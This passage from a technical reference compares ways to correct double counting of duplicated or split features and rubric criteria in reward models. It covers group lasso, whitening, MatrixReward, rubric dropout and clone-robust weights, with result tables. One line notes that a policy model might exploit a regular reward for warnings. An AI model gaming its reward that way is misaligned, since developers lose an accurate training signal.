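Fu and colleagues also had a language model merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones. Accuracy fell for every model they tried.

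| Model | RewardBench 2, similar criteria kept | RewardBench 2, merged | JudgeBench, similar criteria kept | JudgeBench, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.2% | 46.2% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 52.7% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 57.1% |

These losses are large, so merging criteria this way is risky. But the merging step also removed conflicting criteria, and it may have deleted useful ones that only looked similar, so the losses don't prove that repeated criteria deserve extra weight.

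Merging similar criteria also gives the verifier fewer chances to correct a mistake. If it judges each criterion correctly 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority result from three similar criteria is right about 90 per cent of the time. This is a reason to keep all three, but their combined weight could equal that of one criterion.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that most of the benefit of using several roles comes from new criteria. With Qwen2.5-3B, a rubric from a single general evaluator was 40.3 per cent accurate on RewardBench 2. Combining the lists from five runs of the same evaluator raised accuracy to 43.9 per cent, while using the five roles raised it to 51.2 per cent. If the benefit came mainly from repetition, the five runs should have done nearly as well as the five roles, since they would probably repeat criteria at least as often.

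A more direct test would keep every criterion and change only the weights. One version would give each similar criterion its full weight, and the other would split the weight of a single criterion among them. If the first version predicted people's preferences better, the repetition would be evidence that the quality matters more to them.

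## Ways to correct the weights, and how well they work

The simplest correction for double counting is to let similar features share the weight of one. Four copies then count as much as one feature, but each of four exclusive parts gets only a quarter of the weight it should have. Developers often don't know which kind of split a dictionary has produced, so a good correction has to pass three tests. It should keep a value's total weight the same when copies replace a single feature, do the same when exclusive parts replace it, and keep distinct values separate, so that honesty doesn't lose weight just because honest answers are usually safe too. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

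### Scaling one feature at a time

As the running example of 100 rated pairs showed, scaling under ridge can correct for copies or for exclusive parts, but not for both. (Scaling by the variance under an absolute-value penalty can do both in some cases.)

Scaling can even make the weight less accurate. Suppose safety covers two equally common topics, each with two copies. The copies raise the weight and the split into topics lowers it. In ordinary ridge with λ = 100, these effects happen to cancel, giving 0.5, the weight of a single feature. Scaling the four features to equal size removes only the effect of the split, so the weight rises to 0.67.

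### Penalising a value's whole contribution

Statisticians often penalise related features as a group. The group lasso penalises the length of a group's list of coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares), usually multiplied by √k for a group of k features. If four copies of a feature share a total weight W, each has a coefficient of W/4 and the length is W/2. Multiplying by √4 gives a penalty of W, the same as for a single feature. Four exclusive parts each need the full W, so their length is 2W and the penalty is 4W.

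*Correlated variables in regression* (2012) describes a better penalty for strongly correlated features, based on the size of the group's combined contribution to the predictions. According to the paper, this "groupwise prediction penalty" doesn't depend on how the features are parameterised. If a split only redescribes safety, safety's contribution to every answer's score stays the same, and so does the penalty.

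However, the usual formula still includes the factor √k, which undoes this advantage. *Predicting Responses from Weighted Networks with Node Covariates* (2022) instead bases the factor on the group's rank, which is the number of independent features in it. Four copies have a rank of 1, and four exclusive parts have a rank of 4. The table shows the total weight of safety in the running example. The last row uses a squared penalty with λ = 100, and the others use λ = 20.

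| Penalty on the group | One feature | Four copies | Four exclusive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the coefficients | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Length of the coefficients × √k | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Size of the contribution × √k | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Size of the contribution × √rank | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Size of the contribution | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean square of the contribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

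The factor is there because a group with more independent features can fit more noise, and nothing else corrects for this.

The mean-square penalty has the same weakness. In the earlier example with four unequally common topics, the single pair about bombs has almost no effect under ordinary ridge. The mean-square penalty gives all four topics a weight of 0.5, which is right if the ratings are right. But if the rater mistakenly preferred the unsafe answer in the pair about bombs, the weight for bombs becomes −0.5, and the model rewards bomb recipes.

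A developer can avoid this by using ordinary ridge regression and adding a shared feature that is active in every safety case, much like the parent feature in a Matryoshka dictionary. Fraud, insults, private data and bombs then get total weights of 0.63, 0.55, 0.46 and 0.42. If the rating about bombs is mistaken, its weight falls only to 0.39, because the other 99 pairs support the shared feature. This arrangement isn't perfectly neutral, since the average weight is 0.59 instead of 0.5. If the features are copies of each other, the shared feature would just be another copy.

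### Short training runs and penalties without groups

A penalty has little effect if training stops early. A developer can instead change the features before training. *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models* (2012) recommends orthonormalising each group, which replaces its features with uncorrelated combinations of equal size. According to *Principal component-guided sparse regression* (2018), the ordinary group penalty is then equivalent to penalising the group's contribution.

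In the running example, this correction turns four copies back into one feature and doubles the activations of four exclusive parts. Gradient descent then raises safety's weight at the same speed whether safety is a single feature, four copies or four exclusive parts, so stopping early is harmless. With Adam, the correction would give the exclusive parts too much weight. A short run on all the pairs that moves a single feature's coefficient to 0.2 also moves each exclusive part's coefficient to 0.2, but the doubled activations make the resulting weight 0.4.

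Orthonormalising also magnifies rare features. With SARM's 80,000 training pairs, a feature active at a strength of 1 in only eight of them would have its activations multiplied by 100. *Principal component-guided sparse regression* adds that the method fails when a group has more features than examples, and that it mixes the original features, so a developer can't also select a short list of them.

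All these methods require someone to decide which features form a group. *Group Lasso for generalized linear models in high dimension* (2013) calls this the group lasso's main drawback. One way to avoid this decision is to penalise the mean square of the whole reward. Under squared loss, this penalty multiplies every coefficient by the same number (one half in the running example), so safety and style keep the ratio of weights that best fits the ratings, however many features each has.

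But this penalty can't determine the ratio of two values' weights when the data don't, for example when the safe answer is always the better written one too. Gradient descent from zero then still gives four copies of the safety feature four fifths of the weight. A separate penalty on each group's contribution would divide the weight equally between safety and writing quality. The penalty on the whole reward also shrinks reliable and noisy features by the same proportion, so it loses much of the benefit of ridge.

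Correlations can help group features. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) clusters predictors only if they are very highly correlated, for example above 0.9, and gives each cluster an equal share of the prior probability. A high threshold would keep honesty and safety separate if their correlation were, say, 0.6, but it would also leave exclusive parts in separate clusters, each with a full share. The method concerns which predictors a model includes, but a developer could use the same clusters to find copies.

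### Whitening correlated criteria

Whitening is a linear transformation that makes scores uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to set rubric weights without human preference data. The paper's method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with criteria that a language model writes after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Filters then remove criteria that repeat others or favour a weaker model's answers. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and the method then has to deal with the overlap between them.

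The weights are

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a list of ones. Suppose four criteria have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and a fifth has the same variance and no correlation with them. The fifth keeps a weight of 1 and an influence of 1 under every rule in the table.

| Rule | Weight of each of the four | Joint influence of the four |
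|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 3.85 |
| Σ^(−1/2) | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| Σ^(−1) | 0.27 | 1.04 |

Whitening removes only part of the double counting. Under the Σ^(−1/2) rule, a block of k criteria that is uncorrelated with the rest has a joint influence of √k, however correlated its criteria are with each other. Four near copies of one criterion therefore count twice as much as a single criterion, just as four unrelated criteria would.

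The rule also raises the weight of exclusive parts. If half of the answers show safety, and safety is split into four equally common exclusive parts, each part gets twice the coefficient of a single safety feature. The Σ^(−1) rule almost removes the effect of copies, but here it gives each exclusive part four times the coefficient of a single feature.

The full inverse can also produce negative weights. Suppose a general criterion has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two narrower ones, which have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The Σ^(−1) rule gives the general criterion a weight of −0.31 and each narrower one 0.94, so an answer would lose points for meeting the general criterion. The Σ^(−1/2) rule gives the general criterion a weight of 0.44 and each narrower one 0.83.

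Shen, Qiu and colleagues derive their rule from an upper limit on how often the rubric picks the wrong answer. The weights that minimize this limit are Σ^(−1)μ, where μ measures how well each criterion separates good answers from bad ones. Without labels, μ is unknown, so they assume that the criteria are about equally informative after whitening. In the example, this means assuming that each of the four correlated criteria is 1.92 times as informative as the fifth. If all five were equally informative before whitening, the formula would give the Σ^(−1) weights.

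Shen, Qiu and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the same kind of rubric. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher on the rubric.

| Judge and test set | Equal weights | Model assigns the weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, human preferences | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
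| Llama 3.1 405B, human preferences | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

Whitening scored 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than equal weights, but only 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than weights from a language model. The JudgeBench test used 350 pairs, so a lead of 0.9 points there is a difference of about three pairs.

A test of longer rubrics is more relevant to splitting. The procedure normally stops after the filters have rejected 15 proposed criteria. When the researchers let it continue until 20 had been rejected, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0 to 66.3 per cent, while accuracy with whitened weights barely changed, from 73.3 to 73.1 per cent. We would expect this if the extra criteria overlapped with earlier ones and whitening limited the effect of the overlap.

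Whitening fails the third test because it doesn't distinguish two criteria that measure the same value from two that measure different values that tend to occur together. If honesty and safety have a correlation of 0.6, whitening lowers the weight of each from 1 to 0.79 relative to an unrelated criterion such as style, even though nobody has decided that they matter less. The correlation also depends on the sample. Answers from a careless model may be both unsafe and misleading, and adding many of them would lower the weights of both values further.

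The theory behind the rule is about correlations between the criteria's mistakes, and using those would be less of a problem. But a developer without labels can measure only correlations between the scores, and two accurate criteria will have correlated scores because good answers meet both.

### MatrixReward

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, also use correlations, but recalculate the weights for every prompt during training. The model in training writes eight answers, and a judge compares every pair of answers on every criterion. This gives each answer a win rate on each criterion. The weight of criterion k is proportional to

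σₖ Σ (1 − ρₖₗ)

where σₖ is the spread of the win rates on criterion k, ρₖₗ is its correlation with another criterion l, and the sum is over all the other criteria. The method combines these weights with prior weights from the rubric. It then scores each answer by its distance from two reference profiles, which combine the best and the worst results on each criterion.

In the paracetamol example, the dose, the warnings and readability each start with a third of the weight. Suppose four exact copies replace the warnings criterion, and the three qualities are uncorrelated and equally spread. With equal prior weights, the formula gives warnings a total weight of 0.44, compared with 0.67 if all six items were weighted equally. In an ordinary weighted sum, warnings would count 1.6 times as much as the dose. The full method slightly overcorrects for exact copies, because its distance calculation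 squares each difference before adding them. This further reduces the effect of copies, so warnings end up counting 0.8 times as much as the dose.

Mutually exclusive parts cause no trouble if only one of them applies to each prompt, because the eight answers tie on the others, which then have no effect on the reward. But distinct values that are correlated still lose weight, as they do under whitening.

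Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts and averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

| Version of the method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.02 |
| Prior weights only | 60.24 |
| Weights from the win rates' distribution, ignoring correlations | 61.46 |
| Weights from principal components | 62.16 |
| Ordinary weighted sum instead of distances | 59.83 |
| Distances adjusted for covariance | 61.05 |

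The full method scored 1.56 points higher than the version that ignores correlations, but the two also measure spread differently, so the gain isn't due to correlations alone. The rubrics had only three to five criteria, and the model that wrote them had instructions to avoid duplicates, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method would handle a badly split rubric.

The covariance adjustment in the last row is a form of whitening. Shen, Liu and colleagues note that it gives less weight to qualities that the criteria share. It scored almost two points lower than plain distances, which fits the concern that whitening removes useful agreement along with repetition.

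### Dropping similar criteria together

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step, without changing the weights. This keeps a model from relying on the same shortcut at every step. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria.

Leaving out criteria at random works less well when a rubric contains copies of the same criterion. If there are four copies and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being left out, the chance that all four are missing is about 6 per cent. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups, which raises that chance to 50 per cent.

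The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. A weaker judge gave the rewards, and a stronger judge scored the models on other test sets. For the 8B model, ordinary dropout of about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Block dropout added another 0.8 and 1.5 points. Across all three sizes and both subjects, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. It also reduced the share of criteria that the weaker judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

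Most of these comparisons use one training run per method. The exception is the 4B medical model, where the researchers ran each method twice. Block dropout scored higher in the comparison they report (25.9 to 23.1) but lower in the earlier one (25.1 to 26.2). The advantage is plausible because it appears in all six reported settings, but its size is uncertain.

Block dropout doesn't correct the weights. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that ordinary dropout only rescales the average training signal before the final normalisation, and the same is true when whole blocks have an equal chance of being left out. On average, four copies of a warning still have four times the weight of one. Block dropout makes the reward for warnings less regular, which may stop a model from exploiting it, but warnings still earn too much reward.

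The blocks also show how hard it is to group criteria by wording. In a rubric about an elbow injury in small children, one block includes a requirement to say that the injury is most common between ages 2 and 3, and another includes a requirement to give this peak as "2 to 3 years" in a separate sentence. These requirements are near duplicates, but the method could drop one and keep the other.

Some criteria depend on each other without repeating each other. For instance, an answer should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the credit for a criterion when an answer fails that criterion's prerequisites, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6. This method doesn't address double counting, because two duplicate criteria with no prerequisites would keep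 their full combined weight.

### Clone-robust weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer start from rules that any fair weighting should follow when some items are near copies, or clones. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, mainly have in mind benchmarks that average many tests, but their method works for any list of items if someone supplies a distance between them. The weights add up to one and have to meet five conditions:

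- Every item has a positive weight.
- Items in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
- Items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- Moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Adding a clone hardly changes the weights of items beyond a set distance from it.

The last condition keeps the total weight of a neighbourhood the same when a clone is added. If distant items keep their weights and all the weights add up to one, the clone and the items near it must share the weight those items had before. The researchers show that a stricter rule, which always gives a set of clones the same total weight as the original item, can conflict with treating close items equally.

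The construction draws a ball of the same radius around every item. Each point inside a ball counts as one vote, split equally among all the items whose balls contain it. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. In one dimension, with a radius of 1, suppose style is at position 0 and four copies of safety are almost exactly at 10. The four safety balls cover nearly the same two units of length, so safety gets about half of the votes and each copy gets about an eighth. If the safety items are at 10, 11, 12 and 13 instead, their balls cover five units and safety gets 0.71 of the votes, compared with 0.80 if all five items had equal weight.

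The result depends on the radius and the distance measure, and the researchers leave the choice of measure to the user. If the measure is based on meaning, four exclusive parts of safety may be close together and share one weight, which is too little for each. A measure based on how often features are active together would put copies close together and exclusive parts far apart, so it would handle both correctly. But it would also put honesty close to safety if the two are usually active together.

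The method is also harder to use in high dimensions, and developers often represent the meaning of a text as a list of several hundred numbers. In 768 dimensions, two balls whose centres are only a tenth of a radius apart share about 17 per cent of their volume, so the method would treat the items as mostly separate. To avoid this, the radius would have to be very large compared with the distance between clones.

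### Duplicated answers

The answers that people compare can also be near copies of each other, as features can. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a slightly reworded answer can substantially change the rewards of all the others when the reward is fitted in the standard way, using a Bradley–Terry model with a squared penalty on the rewards.

This happens when people disagree with one another, because the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose there are three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Romance beats art in 60 per cent of comparisons and food in 70 per cent, while art beats food in 85 per cent. Romance therefore averages 65 per cent and art 62.5. If someone adds a copy of the food description, romance's average rises to 67 per cent and art's to 70, which puts art first even though no one's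 preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar reversal in an experiment that used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of reader. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art ranked highest when the data included extra near copies.

Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then weight each comparison in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, and also weight the penalty on each reward. They prove that this method is robust to near copies, and in the experiment the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

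Individual answers can still get odd weights. In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the third gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and lowers the original's to 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise this because two nearly identical items should have similar weights. The combined weight changes much less, from 0.375 for the third answer alone to 0.42 for the pair.

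This remedy balances the answers in the training data, but it doesn't correct for split features. A reward model fitted to perfectly balanced answers could still have one style feature and four copies of a safety feature, so a developer may need to deal with both unbalanced answers and split features.

### Editing a whole value

A developer who wants to change how heavily a finished reward model weights safety can avoid most of these difficulties by editing the value as a whole. The developer groups the safety features, sets a target for their combined contribution, and measures the result on answers not used in the edit.

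Labels are a reasonable starting point for the groups, but the developer should also check which features are active in the same answers. The developer has to decide how to group features that mix values, such as one for polite refusals, and it helps to repeat the edit with and without them. The choice of groups can itself skew the weights, as in the asymmetry bias in value trees. If every group gets the same target, making privacy a separate group from safety doubles their combined weight.

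The target should be one value's total weight relative to another's, such as "a safe answer gains twice as much reward as a well-written one". Influence is a poor target because it changes with the set of answers. The developer can measure the total weight on pairs of answers that differ only in safety or only in style, as in the proposed test of dictionary width.

Suppose the safe answer leads by an average of 1.2 points in the safety pairs, and the better-written answer leads by 1.0 in the style pairs. The target for safety is then 2.0, so the developer multiplies every coefficient in the safety group by 2.0/1.2, or 1.67. If the lead on new pairs rises only to 1.8, the group is incomplete. The group contributed 0.9 points of the original lead, and features outside it contributed the other 0.3. The developer can either look for the missing features or multiply the group's original coefficients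 by 1.89.

This procedure works for copies without anyone having to count them, because it measures their combined effect. For exclusive parts, the developer should measure each kind of case separately. In the earlier example with four unequally common topics, the ridge weights give safety an average weight of 0.30 over all cases. Multiplying every coefficient by 1.66 raises that average to the target of 0.5 but leaves the weight for bombs below 0.02. Rare and dangerous cases need their own test pairs and sometimes their own correction factor.

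The developer should recheck the style pairs after the edit, because a feature in the safety group may also reward politeness. If training continues, the developer should repeat all the measurements.

### The remedies compared

A "yes" that depends on groups is only as good as the groups themselves.

| Remedy | Neutral to copies | Neutral to exclusive parts | Keeps distinct values apart |
|---|---|---|---|
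| Ridge, features scaled to equal size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge, activations divided by √k | Yes | No | Yes, with correct groups |
| Absolute-value penalty, features scaled by variance | Yes, for 0/1 activations | Yes, for 0/1 activations | Yes |
| Group lasso with the factor √k | Yes | No | Yes, with correct groups |
| Mean-square penalty on each group's contribution | Yes | Yes | Yes, with correct groups |
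| Mean-square penalty on the whole reward | Yes, if the data settle the weights | Yes, if the data settle the weights | Yes, if the data settle the weights |
| Whitening with Σ^(−1/2) | Partly | No | No |
| Weights from Σ^(−1) | Nearly | No | No |
| MatrixReward | Nearly | Yes, if one part applies per prompt | No |
| Block dropout | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clone-robust weights | Yes, if the distance between copies is small | Yes, if the distance between parts is large | Depends on the distance |
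| Weighted fit for duplicated answers | Doesn't address features | Doesn't address features | Doesn't address features |
| Editing a whole value | Yes | Yes, if each kind of case is measured | Yes, with correct groups |
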